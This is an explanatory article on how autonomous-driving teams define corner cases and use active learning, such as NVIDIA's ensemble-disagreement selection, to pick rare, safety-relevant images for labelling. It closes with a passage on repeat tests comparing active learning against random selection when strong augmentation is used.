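# Selecting Corner Cases and Using Active Learning to Build Safety-Relevant Training Datasets

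## Corner cases, active learning and why random sampling misses rare events

A self-driving car's perception model turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a description of what is around the car and where. Developers train it on recorded images in which people have marked the cars, pedestrians and other things it should recognise. The model becomes good at recognising what appears often in these images, but it is much less reliable on corner cases, the rare or unexpected inputs that matter for safety, such as a loose tyre in the lane. Each kind of corner case is very rare, but there are a great many kinds, which engineers collectively call the long tail of driving.

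Test cars record far more data than people can label, so someone has to choose which recordings to label. That choice largely determines which rare cases the model learns. In active learning, the current model's outputs help to pick the samples that people label next, and the developer then retrains the model on them.

### Scoring a perception model

Most of the evidence concerns two tasks. In object detection, the model outputs a box around each object together with a class, such as "cyclist". In semantic segmentation, it assigns every pixel of the image to a class. Researchers judge both with intersection over union (IoU), the area that prediction and truth share divided by the area that they cover between them. Counted in pixels,

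IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pixels that the model rightly assigned to the class, FP the number that it wrongly assigned and FN the number that it missed. The average of this value over classes or images goes by the name of mIoU. For boxes, take a detector whose box has the right size, 100 by 100 pixels, but sits 20 pixels too far to the left. The two boxes share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A test that asks for 0.5 counts the object as found. A test that asks for 0.75 counts it as missed.

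Suppose a set of images contains 20 pedestrians and the detector outputs ten boxes, eight of them correct. Its precision (the share of boxes that are correct) is 80% and its recall (the share of pedestrians found) is 40%. Each box has a confidence value, and accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one number, which *TriO* (2026), a paper on recognising arbitrary obstacles, defines as the area under the precision-recall curve. Average recall (AR) leaves out precision and averages recall over lenient and strict IoU thresholds.

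### What counts as a corner case

Researchers have never settled on one definition. This matters in practice, because the definition determines what a search through the recordings brings back.

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) gave an early definition of a corner case, which later papers quote as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location". All of these conditions must hold at once. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the picture and a distant pedestrian who behaves erratically are both unpredictable, but neither is a corner case because the car will not run into them. A sudden event that the system can predict does not count either, since the system should be able to cope with it.

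The definition also describes how to detect corner cases. One network segments the frame and supplies the class and position of each object. A second predicts the current frame from the preceding ones, and the gap between the predicted and actual images measures how unexpected the frame is. A final step combines the two outputs into a score between 0 and 1, so a developer can run the system over stored video and keep only the highest-scoring frames for training. However, Bolte and colleagues count only eight mobile classes as relevant (people, riders and vehicles), which excludes objects such as a mattress lying in the lane.

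*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) keeps this definition and sorts corner cases into five levels, from the easiest to the hardest to detect in theory.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The picture that the sensor delivers | Sunlight at the end of a tunnel overexposes the image |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | A car from continental Europe leaves the Channel Tunnel, and everyone drives on the left |
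| Object | A single unfamiliar thing | A bear stands in the middle of a residential street |
| Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or number | A tree lies on the street after a storm |
| Scenario | A course of events over several frames | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

They wrote their examples almost as instructions, so that a team could record them. The levels also serve as a checklist for a dataset and help match a detection method to its target. Detecting a scenario-level corner case requires a sequence of frames, while corner cases at the other four levels show up in a single image. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, still describes corner cases in much the same way.

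A list of examples reflects what people find odd, which may not be what a model gets wrong. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, instead defines a corner case as any input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour, whether or not it is rare. By this definition, corner cases depend on the model as well as the data. Two models trained on the same images can have different ones, because a network's architecture, badly calibrated confidence values or a mismatch between training and deployment can each cause a failure.

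Developers can quantify that idea by multiplying the expected loss on a sample (the size of the model's error) by a weight for the sample's relevance. The sample counts as a corner case if the product exceeds a threshold. A cyclist a few metres ahead, for example, gets a larger weight than one near the horizon. Developers can then rank samples by how much training on them could improve the model, and a sample stops counting as a corner case once the model has learnt it. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the loss on unlabelled recordings is only an estimate.

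Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, start from the training data. They point to a contradiction in the older scheme: it lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, while the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. Their own definition says that a new input x with label y is a corner case if and only if

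P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. A semantic corner case has an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar picture. In a co-variate one the objects are familiar but the whole picture looks different, as in fog.

With this definition, a developer needs only the training set and a way to measure distance from it, not a catalogue of scenarios. Once the training set covers fog, fog is no longer a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues name two ways to extend this coverage, active learning and data augmentation (making new training samples by altering old ones, for example by adding artificial fog). However, the definition no longer requires a corner case to be relevant. Their illustration of a corner case for a model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of city streets, includes an aeroplane, which Bolte and colleagues ruled out. A child who runs out from behind a parked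 car, meanwhile, may not be a perception problem under this definition, since the difficulty lies in driving slowly enough beforehand.

To find co-variate cases, Schmidt and colleagues ran each image through part of a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, condensed the network's internal features into one vector and measured how densely the training images cluster around that vector. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a more unusual score than a familiar one. A value of 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The method scored more than 99 on Indian roads, on a second German dataset, on real fog, rain, snow and night, and on rain rendered onto Cityscapes images. It scored 84.5 on fog rendered onto Cityscapes. Some of the near-perfect scores probably reflect a change of camera as well as a change of scene, and Schmidt and colleagues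 themselves suspect that camera differences explain why rendered rain scored slightly lower. For semantic cases they offer only a few pictures, in which two networks pick out a frisbee and a bear.

The weak result on fog is less worrying than it looks, because the method mostly overlooked fog that did little harm. The AUROC was 67.8 in the thinnest of three fogs and 98.5 in the densest, while the mIoU of P2F, one of the two networks, fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. Schmidt and colleagues report a correlation of more than 90% between detection and harm, but that figure is based on only three fog levels.

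They also combined the two types by rendering fog onto Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road. For U3HS, the AP on obstacles fell from 55.8% in clear air to 50.1% in the densest fog, and the false-positive rate rose from 26.1% to 40.8%. For P2F, the AP was 66.6% in clear air and 69.6% in dense fog. Whether a second rare condition makes obstacles harder to detect therefore depends on the network. The best AUROC for detecting the fog itself was 88.2.

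### CODA, and what has happened since

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measured how well the standard detectors of the time handled corner cases on real roads. Its dataset contains 1,500 scenes from three public collections, with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. Each object blocks the car's path or is about to, and either belongs to an uncommon class, such as dogs or strollers, or is an unusual example of a common class. Most of the objects are traffic cones and barriers.

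Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on three large driving datasets. They counted a corner case as found if the detector drew a box on it, whatever class it assigned. Mean average recall on the corner cases ranged from 5.4% for the worst detector to 12.8% for the best, RetinaNet trained on BDD100K. The same detector reached 40.4% on BDD100K's own images. The researchers used recall instead of AP because the annotators had marked only the corner cases, so every ordinary car a detector correctly found would have lowered its precision.

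Two features of the test push these figures down. More than nine in ten of the marked objects belong to classes outside the common ones, and a detector trained only on common classes has not learnt to detect a dog, for example. Also, for the collection that supplied 1,057 of the scenes, the search had removed every object that a strong detector already recognised, leaving only hard ones. On the common classes, which give a fairer picture, RetinaNet found 27.5%, still a steep drop.

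*1st Place Solution for SSLAD Challenge 2022* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry in a competition on CODA, which reached a corner-case recall of 80%. Entries were ranked by the sum of four scores, with a maximum of 4. Data augmentation raised the sum from 1.64 to 1.77 on the validation images. Adding ten million unlabelled images, with labels predicted by the model, and making several refinements brought it to 2.40 on the test images. Training on CODA's labelled validation set then raised it to 3.07, the largest single gain.

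Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving*, reached 76.6% using 5,100 labelled driving images, only 100 of them from CODA. ORE, a detector meant to flag unknown objects, got 5.3% in their comparison. The 100 CODA images do not explain the whole result, since the final model had first trained on about 1.7 million annotated images of everyday objects. These scores are also not directly comparable with the 12.8%, because Li and colleagues later added 8,711 scenes to CODA. Still, the results show clearly enough that detectors find these objects once they have trained on something similar. A single example is not enough, since average recall stayed below 7% when Li and colleagues gave two methods designed for scarce data one example of each class.

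More recent tests require descriptions in words. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024) turned 9,768 CODA scenes into a benchmark, CODA-LM, with questions about the whole scene, one marked region and what the driver should do. In *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026), the UniVLT model scored 7.25 out of 10 on marked regions and 5.18 on whole scenes, where it still had the best result in the comparison. Describing a marked object seems to be easier than describing a whole scene.

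Corner cases are harder still to recognise in video. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips of corner cases. When asked whether anything unusual or dangerous was happening, GPT-5 answered yes for 97.8% of the clips. The right answer was always yes, so this figure doesn't show whether GPT-5 can tell corner cases from ordinary driving. Its explanation matched the actual event in 46.5% of cases, the highest figure for any model, but the match fell to 31.2% when the prompt only asked for a description of the frames. Models fine-tuned for driving had no consistent advantage. Stronger general models than GPT-5 have appeared since, so these numbers date quickly.

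### The arithmetic of rarity

Training on corner cases helps a lot, but labeling more randomly chosen frames is an inefficient way to collect them. If a type of scene appears in one of every 10,000 frames, a team that labels 50,000 frames at random can expect 5 examples, with about a one-in-eight chance of getting two or fewer. To collect 500 examples, it would have to label about 5 million frames. If the scene is ten times rarer, 50,000 labeled frames contain half an example on average, and there is about a 60% chance that they contain none.

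Even the figure of 500 overstates how many different encounters the data contains, because consecutive video frames show the same encounter. If the camera records ten frames a second and each encounter lasts five seconds, five million frames cover about 139 hours of driving, and the 500 examples come from ten encounters, with 50 frames each.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, counts inputs as corner cases if they are so rare that a randomly selected dataset is unlikely to contain them. It asks developers to document that they have searched for corner cases.

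About 0.1% of the one million scenes in ONCE, the largest of CODA's three sources, ended up in the CODA dataset. At that rate, labelling 50,000 random scenes would yield about 53 scenes with corner cases, spread over 32 classes of object. Li and colleagues therefore filtered the scenes before people reviewed them. Their program grouped the lidar points into objects, projected these onto the camera image, removed buildings, vegetation and other background, and then removed everything that an existing detector recognised. About a tenth of the scenes remained, and reviewers found a corner case in roughly one in a hundred of those, compared with one in a thousand without filtering.

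The filter misses some corner cases, and nobody looks at what it discards. On a separate set of hand-picked corner cases, it found 44.9% of the large objects and 23.8% of the medium-sized ones at an IoU of 0.5. That was far better than an ordinary detector, but the filter still missed most of these objects, so the true share in ONCE is probably higher than 0.1%.

Human checking remains slow even with such help. In CODA, two other annotators verified each annotator's work. Five annotators needed four months to select and annotate the 1,709 dashcam clips, even though OpenAI's o3 model wrote the first draft of the descriptions. Manalu and colleagues also found that some types of event are rare even within collections of rare events. Their main source contained 9,142 clips of collisions and 626 of other hazards, because people mostly collect dashcam footage to document accidents. *Seeing Clearly,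 Reasoning Confidently* (2026) notes that vulnerable road users such as pedestrians are among the less frequent classes in CODA-LM.

Searching the recordings cannot find a scene that the cars never recorded, but developers can create one by augmentation or in a simulator. According to *ExceptionDrive*, real recordings look realistic but give little control over rare hazards, while simulation gives that control but looks less realistic.

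### The active learning loop

Unlike the filter for CODA, which ran once with fixed rules, active learning repeats the search and updates it as the model improves. With a budget of 50,000 labels, the loop might run as follows.

1. Train. People label 10,000 random images, and the developer trains a first detector on them.
2. Score the pool. The detector processes every unlabelled image, and a formula turns its outputs into a selection score.
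3. Choose a batch of 10,000. The simplest rule takes the highest scores, but those may belong to near-identical frames. *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026) therefore takes a larger group of uncertain images first and then picks a varied batch from within it.
4. Label. People annotate the batch, which moves from the pool to the training set.
5. Retrain, and go back to step 2 until the money runs out or the detector is good enough.

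*Portable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2026) states the usual aim of active learning as the best performance on a predefined validation set for the least annotation. If that validation set is a random sample of 10,000 images, it contains about one example of the scene from the calculation above. An active learning loop can then succeed by this measure without helping with the corner case, so a good validation score may not mean that the model is good enough.

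Methods differ mainly in the score they use to select data, called the acquisition function. According to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), the best choice depends on the label budget and dataset size. Many acquisition functions measure the model's uncertainty, which can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. A detector that was never trained on e-scooters has this kind of uncertainty about them, and a few hundred labelled examples will reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. If a distant figure is six blurred pixels high, the annotator cannot tell a pedestrian from a post either, and a thousand more such labels will not help. A score that mixes the two can use much of the label budget on objects too blurred to identify.

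A common way to isolate epistemic uncertainty is to use an ensemble, several models trained separately on the same task. Their predictions tend to agree where training data was plentiful and differ where it was missing. Formulas such as entropy and mutual information, discussed with NVIDIA's test in the next section, turn the models' outputs into a score. *Distance to Class Prototypes* (2026) points out that an ensemble multiplies training compute and memory requirements, and that scoring by repeated passes through the model becomes impractical when the unlabelled pool is orders of magnitude larger than the labelled set and still growing.

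A more basic worry is that a model can be wrong without being uncertain. Bolte and colleagues warned in 2019 that networks are overconfident and assign unknown objects to known classes. As an alternative to their density method, Schmidt and colleagues tried averaging U3HS's per-pixel uncertainty over each image. On Indian roads, this score had an AUROC of 9.5, where chance would give 50, because it generally rated the unfamiliar roads as less uncertain than familiar ones. An active learning loop that selected images by this score would have kept choosing familiar streets for labeling.

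## NVIDIA's night-time test: choosing images by disagreement between models

A selection score based on one network's confidence fails when that network is confident but wrong. NVIDIA's production system instead ranks images by how much the detectors in an ensemble disagree. In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) explain how the system works and compare its choices with those of human experts on a pool of two million night-time images.

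### Entropy and mutual information

Each detector in the system divides the image into a grid. For every cell and every class it outputs a probability p that an object of that class has its box centred there. The simplest score for a cell is the entropy of p,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. Haussmann and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, which would reverse the ranking if anyone took it literally. Aghdam, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Deep Detection Neural Networks*, an earlier study of pedestrian detection, give it correctly.

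Entropy mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. To separate the two, the NVIDIA system computes the mutual information across its ensemble,

MI = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_E)] / E,

where p₁ to p_E are the probabilities from the E models and p̄ is their average. Chitta, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning*, treat the first term as the total uncertainty and the second as the aleatoric part. What remains is roughly the epistemic part.

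Suppose two detectors estimate the probability that a particular cell contains a cyclist in each of two images. On the first image, both output 0.5. On the second, one outputs 0.95 and the other 0.05. The average is 0.5 for both images, with an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so this entropy cannot rank one image above the other. On the first image, each detector's own entropy is also 0.69, so the mutual information, which is the difference between the two, is 0. On the second, each detector's own entropy is only 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.49. With room for one more image, the system would choose the second.

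However, disagreement only reveals an object that at least one model has partly learnt to detect. If a cyclist is present and both detectors output 0.02, the mutual information is again 0.

Aghdam and colleagues found that selecting images by entropy alone can work worse than selecting them at random. On Caltech Pedestrian, a collection of driving videos, the 7,000 frames with high entropy contained 5,243 pedestrians, against 2,741 in a random selection, but the detector trained on them was less accurate. They explain that a detector can be uncertain and still correct, so entropy picks many frames that it already handles. Their own score subtracts entropies as mutual information does, but it compares neighbouring positions in one network's output instead of the outputs of several networks. It beat random selection clearly on the videos but only slightly on the still images of BDD100K.

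Haussmann and colleagues also tried two other scores. One treats the model's prediction as the true label and measures how much training on it would change the output layer. The other computes entropy for the detector's final boxes instead of for every cell.

### From a map of scores to a batch of images

People label whole images, so the system has to reduce thousands of cell scores to one number. It can take the maximum over all cells and classes, but then a single outlier may determine the image's score. It can also take the average, which favours crowded scenes. Suppose the grid has 1,000 cells. One image contains a single disputed cyclist with a score of 0.49 and zeros elsewhere, and another contains twenty parked cars with 0.05 each. The averages are 0.00049 and 0.00100, so averaging ranks the parked cars higher, while the maximum ranks the cyclist higher. The maximum therefore seems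 better suited to finding rare objects. Aghdam and colleagues compromised by taking the maximum within each region of the image and averaging those maxima. On the videos, this worked much better than plain averaging.

Simply labelling the N images with the highest scores (top-N) can fill a batch with near-identical frames of one video. To avoid this, Haussmann and colleagues convert each image into a vector of network features, measure the distance between vectors and weight that distance by the selection score:

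- *k-means++* starts from a random image and draws each further image with a probability proportional to s × d, where s is the image's score and d its distance from the nearest image already in the batch.
- *Core-set* selection always takes the image with the largest s × d.

For example, a batch might already contain an image of a cyclist at a crossing. The next frame of the same video has a score of 0.49 but a distance of only 0.1, while a frame from another street has a score of 0.30 and a distance of 0.8. Multiplying score by distance gives 0.049 and 0.24, so core-set picks the frame from the other street. If only these two frames were left, k-means++ would pick that frame with a probability of 83%. A third method, sparse modelling, adjusts all the scores together so that two similar images rarely both make the batch. It needs so much computation that the researchers could compare the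 diversity methods only on batches of 10,000 images.

### The offline study

For their main experiments, the researchers simulated active learning on 847,000 images that NVIDIA had already labelled, with another 33,000 for testing. The labels covered cars, pedestrians, bicycles, traffic signs and traffic lights. The researchers trained six detectors on 100,000 random images and used them to score the rest. They then added 200,000 images and trained a new detector from scratch. They measured performance with wMAP, a mean of the average precision over classes and object sizes. Chitta and colleagues, who worked with the same data, note that wMAP gives more weight to large objects, so an improvement on distant pedestrians counts for less.

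| Selection score | Combined by | wMAP | Boxes to label (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 73.36 | 3.70 |
| Mutual information, one model with dropout | – | 71.98 | 3.10 |
| Entropy per cell | Maximum | 75.21 | 5.30 |
| Entropy per cell | Average | 73.53 | 6.82 |
| Gradient | Maximum | 74.98 | 6.42 |
| Gradient | Average | 74.72 | 4.18 |
| Entropy of final boxes | Maximum | 74.40 | 6.90 |
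| Entropy of final boxes | Sum | 75.71 | 7.11 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | Maximum | 75.30 | 4.77 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | Average | 74.86 | 6.03 |

The highest wMAP belongs to the summed entropy of the final boxes, but this score favours images full of objects, and annotators have to draw every one of them. Mutual information with the maximum comes within 0.41 points of it and needs a third fewer boxes, which is why Haussmann and colleagues preferred it. Even so, it required 29% more boxes than random choice. For the same number of boxes a team could have labelled about 29% more random images, and the study doesn't include that comparison, so the lead of 1.94 points probably flatters the method a little. (The text of the paper also names averaging as the better way to combine cell entropies, whereas the table clearly favours the maximum.)

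Dropout avoids the need to train an ensemble of separate models. A developer instead runs one network many times, randomly switching off parts of it, and treats the runs as separate models. In this test, a detector trained on images chosen this way performed worse than one trained on randomly chosen images.

The ranking helps identify which images are useful for training. Images with the lowest mutual information produced a wMAP of 68.01, more than five points below random choice, and a mix of the highest and lowest scored 74.02. Selecting for diversity improved results further. In the experiment with batches of 10,000, random choice scored 69.70, top-N 70.38 and the best core-set variant 71.33. All ten diversity variants beat random choice, but only eight beat top-N, so the choice of feature network and distance measure matters.

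### How much of the gain came from repetition

The researchers then ran the loop for three rounds with mutual information and top-N selection. They left out diversity sampling because it would have taken too much computation. In one version the system could choose only new images, while in the other it could also choose images already in the training set, which then appeared there more than once and needed no new labels.

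| Training images | Repeats allowed (unique images) | New images only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 70.8 (277,000) | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| 500,000 | 71.9 (355,000) | 70.5 | 68.5 |
| 700,000 | 73.2 (402,000) | 69.5 | 69.2 |

Training on the full dataset gave 69.0, so with repeats the detector did better when trained on fewer than half of the images than when trained on all of them. Haussmann and colleagues write that this version needed only 42% of the labels that random choice did, but 402,000 out of 700,000 is 57%, so 42% appears to be the reduction in labels.

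In the third round, selection without repeats led random choice by only 0.3 points. That lead is a poor measure of how well the score selects images, because the pool was nearly exhausted. Any two sets of 700,000 images from a pool of 847,000 share at least 553,000, so the two detectors had largely the same training data. The first round is a fairer test because the training set was only about a third of the pool, and selection without repeats led by 3.2 points. After that, the images left to choose from were increasingly easy ones, and the method's AP on bicycles fell from 62.0 to 58.0 as the training set grew.

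Unlike the new-only version, the version with repeats showed hard images several times and left out 445,000 images. There is no run with the same 402,000 images used once each, which would separate the two effects. Interpolating between the first two rounds suggests that, with 402,000 images, random choice would have scored about 68.1 and new-only selection about 70.7. The version with repeats scored 73.2. By this rough estimate, choosing the images and repeating the hard ones each contributed about half of its five-point lead over random choice. Any developer with a labelled dataset could get the half that comes from repetition without labelling anything new.

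Chitta and colleagues call the repetition "automatic duplication" and attribute its benefit to a better balance between classes. The third-round figures fit that explanation. Repeats raised AP from 58.0 to 65.3 for bicycles and from 69.1 to 74.7 for persons, while cars, which were already plentiful, stayed at about 92. The repeats helped even though the training procedure already gave more weight to errors on rare classes.

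Extra easy images are less certain to hurt a larger detector. Chitta and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, and on a selected 80% of it. The small network ResNet-18 was slightly more accurate when trained on the selected 80% than on the full set (70.34% against 70.12%), but the larger ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate when trained on the full set (76.30% against 76.18%).

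### Models against experts on night images

The reference detector had already trained on the whole research dataset, which contained few people or bicycles at night. So for the night-time test, the researchers used recording metadata to gather a new pool of two million unlabelled night images. Eight detectors scored them, and the system took the 19,000 highest-ranking images (just under 1% of the pool), alternating between persons and bicycles. Human experts also selected 19,000 images, filtering by metadata and then picking by eye the ones they thought most helpful.

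Annotators labelled both sets. The researchers used 90% of each for training, kept 10% for testing, and repeated the split three times. The gains below are in points of wMAP over the reference detector.

| Test data | Who chose the training images | Bicycle | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Experts | +1.36 | +0.74 | +0.62 |
| Combined | Models | +5.94 | +3.28 | +1.07 |
| Experts' images only | Experts | +2.28 | +1.28 | +0.58 |
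| Experts' images only | Models | +3.18 | +1.35 | +0.28 |

On the combined test data, training on the images chosen by the models improved bicycle detection more than four times as much as training on the images chosen by experts. But the system had chosen part of that test data in the same way as the training images, by picking images on which the detectors disagreed. This favours a detector trained on such images, a bias that selected test sets have in general. On test images chosen only by the experts, bicycle detection improved by 3.18 points with the models' training images and 2.28 points with the experts', and there was almost no difference for persons.

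This second comparison, unlike the first, is biased towards the experts' training images. The models' selection still matched or beat them on persons and bicycles, which is good evidence that it was at least as useful. The tests don't show how much better it was on ordinary night driving, because neither test set is a random sample of it. On the original test set, all the new detectors performed about as well as the reference detector. Haussmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the original test set does not cover all real conditions.

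The paper's text gives the gain for persons from the experts' images as 1.1 points, but the table gives 0.74. The threefold advantage stated in the text fits only the 1.1-point figure. With 0.74, the advantage would be 4.4-fold, about the same as for bicycles. Shapiro's *What Is Active Learning?*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, repeats the ratios of 3 and 4.4 without mentioning the narrower result on the experts' test data.

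Annotation times for the two sets were within 5% of each other, so labelling effort does not explain the difference. The models' selection contained about 12% more objects, with more people and bicycles and fewer cars. Redundancy may also explain some of the difference, because the experts tended to pick consecutive frames from one video and their 19,000 images probably showed far fewer separate encounters. A rule against neighbouring frames might have improved their selection with little extra effort. The experiment also had no comparison group of 19,000 random night images, so it doesn't show how much adding night data without careful selection would have helped.

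Shapiro gives a man on stilts crossing the road as an example of a frame that metadata search would miss. The night test covered ordinary people and bicycles in poor light, not rarities of that kind. For odd objects, Haussmann and colleagues offer only a few sample pictures.

### Selection scores since 2020

Scoring two million images with eight detectors takes 16 million passes before anyone draws a box. Choi, Elezi and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection via Probabilistic Modeling*, work that again involved NVIDIA, obtained both kinds of uncertainty from a single network. For each class and each box coordinate, it outputs a weighted mixture of four bell curves instead of one value. The average width of the curves measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of their centres measures epistemic uncertainty:

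u_al = Σ π_k σ_k² and u_ep = Σ π_k (μ_k − μ̄)²,

where π_k, μ_k and σ_k² are the weight, centre and variance of curve k, and μ̄ is the weighted mean of the centres. If half the weight puts the middle of a box at pixel 100 and half at pixel 140, the epistemic part is 20² = 400, however narrow the curves are.

This also covers errors that NVIDIA's earlier score did not measure directly, since mutual information in that system concerned only whether an object of a class was centred in a cell, not whether its box fitted. Choi and colleagues found that ranking images by uncertainty about the box selected mostly different images from ranking them by uncertainty about the class, with an overlap of at most 14%.

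*Portable Active Learning for Object Detection*, published by Panasonic researchers in May 2026, needs no change to the detector. Detectors usually produce many overlapping raw boxes for one object and then merge them. For each class, the method fits a small logistic classifier on the labelled images. The classifier uses a detection's confidence and its number of raw boxes to estimate how likely the detection is to be correct. The entropy of that estimate is the main part of the selection score, so a confident detection can rank as uncertain if confident detections of that class have often been wrong. In BDD100K, for example, the first detector produced 866 bus detections on the labelled images, and 675 of them were false, many with high confidence.

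The method also reserves more of the budget for rare classes. A class that makes up 2% of all detections gets a weight of 0.98, and one that makes up 60% gets 0.40. Finally, it adds a small bonus for images that contain several rare classes or look unlike those ranked above them.

On BDD100K, the researchers started with a random 2.5% of the 70,000 training images and added 2.5% in each of four rounds. The detector RetinaNet reached a mean AP of 46.7, compared with 45.5 for PPAL, a strong rival method, 44.8 for entropy and 42.2 for random choice. With 7.5% of the images, it reached 43.7, more than random choice achieved with 12.5%. YOLOX-Tiny, a detector small enough for a car's own computer, reached 13.3, compared with 11.5 for random choice. On two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, PPAL needed about 20.7% more annotations on average than the researchers' method.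 These results are averaged over all classes, so they don't show how much the rare classes gained.

*Performance-guided Reinforced Active Learning for Object Detection* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written formula with a selection program trained by reinforcement learning, using the improvement in mean AP as the reward. This makes the choice of evaluation images even more important for corner cases, because the program gets no direct reward for improving detection in kinds of scenes that those images don't include.

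All of these methods take their signal from the detector they are meant to improve. Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Generative Verification*, use an independent model instead. This model receives only the part of the image inside a predicted box. It uses diffusion, a technique better known from image generators, to generate a label for that part ten times, each time from new random noise. Detections whose label matches none of the ten go to the top of the ranking, ordered by the detector's confidence, highest first. If a detector labels a signpost as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.95, entropy-based selection would give the case low priority, whereas this method would send it to the annotators first.

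Zhang and Gong report a mean AP of 31.53 on MS-COCO after the second round and 70.00 on PASCAL VOC 2007, the best figures in their comparison. However, they copied most of the results for other methods from earlier papers, in which random choice also scored lower than in their own experiments. It is fairer to compare each method with random choice from the same experiments, so the figures below give each method's lead over random choice, in points, after the first and second rounds.

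| Method | PASCAL VOC 2007 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three | +0.75, +0.79 | +0.33, +0.19 |
| Mixture of bell curves (Choi and colleagues) | +0.96, +0.96 | +0.58, +0.68 |
| Generative verification | +0.87, +0.62 | +1.16, +1.26 |

By this measure, the new method leads clearly on MS-COCO but not on PASCAL VOC. The MS-COCO lead is somewhat uncertain because the random runs had a standard deviation of about half a point, and some other experiments have found little or no gain over random choice. The ensemble row is not a real test of NVIDIA's system, although Zhang and Gong cite Haussmann and colleagues for it. Its numbers come from Choi and colleagues, who used three models and average entropy, whereas NVIDIA's system used six or eight models and the maximum of mutual information.

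Most of the gain on MS-COCO seems to come from adding a second model rather than running it repeatedly, since a single generated label per box already gave a lead of 0.90 points in both rounds. The second model includes an image encoder trained on millions of other photographs, and Zhang and Gong did not test how much that contributed. They used only one detector, SSD, and no driving data. Their score counts only boxes that the detector has drawn, so a pedestrian it misses completely does not raise an image's rank.

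## Repeat tests of active learning against random choice and strong augmentation

Researchers usually judge a selection method by its lead over random choice, and that lead depends on how well they train the network on the random images. Many researchers who introduce a new score train the network from scratch, without data augmentation, and use the unlabelled images only as a pool to choose from. A developer can improve on all three practices without any selection score. Since 2019, several groups have made these improvements and retested the best-known methods. Most of them used small photographs sorted into classes, which take little compute to test on but differ from driving data in ways that affect the result.

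### How much of the lead survives

In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) tested selection methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 60,000 tiny photographs each, in 10 and 100 classes. They started with labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images and added 2,500 in each of six rounds. Without augmentation, all the selection methods beat random choice on CIFAR-10, the best of them by 3.2 points of accuracy. They then added flips, crops, blanked-out patches and a set of image changes found by an automatic search. Every method became much more accurate, and the selection methods finished within 0.4 points of each other. On CIFAR-100, the best method beat random choice by 1.4 points without augmentation, but the differences were insignificant once augmentation was added.

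Semi-supervised learning also trains the network on the unlabelled images, for example by teaching it to give the same answer for an image and an altered copy of it. With 5,000 random labels, a network trained this way was almost as accurate as networks trained without it on 20,000 actively chosen labels. When Mittal and colleagues combined semi-supervised training with both active selection and random choice, the best selection method led random choice by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the same method struggled to match random choice.

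They also tested semantic segmentation, where labeling takes far more work, on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC. Each round allowed 5,000 mouse clicks, enough to label about 150 images. After five rounds, selecting images by entropy scored 1.1 mIoU points higher than random choice. Semi-supervised training then raised the random baseline by 4.1 points, and no selection method beat it.

Beck, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Evaluation of Deep Active Learning on Image Classification Tasks*, reached a conclusion more favourable to active learning, partly because they counted labels instead of points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, random choice needed 1.4 times as many labels as active learning to reach the same accuracy. With flips and crops it needed 1.8 times as many, so augmentation increased the advantage of active learning. (The paper's printed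 definition inverts this ratio.) On other datasets the factor ranged from 1.3 for CIFAR-100 to 4.5 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The two studies' accuracies on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, in per cent, help to reconcile their results. BADGE, in the last column, combines uncertainty with diversity.

| Labels | Random | Entropy | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.5 |
| 13,000 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
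| 19,000 | 89.1 | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| 25,000 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 92.4 |

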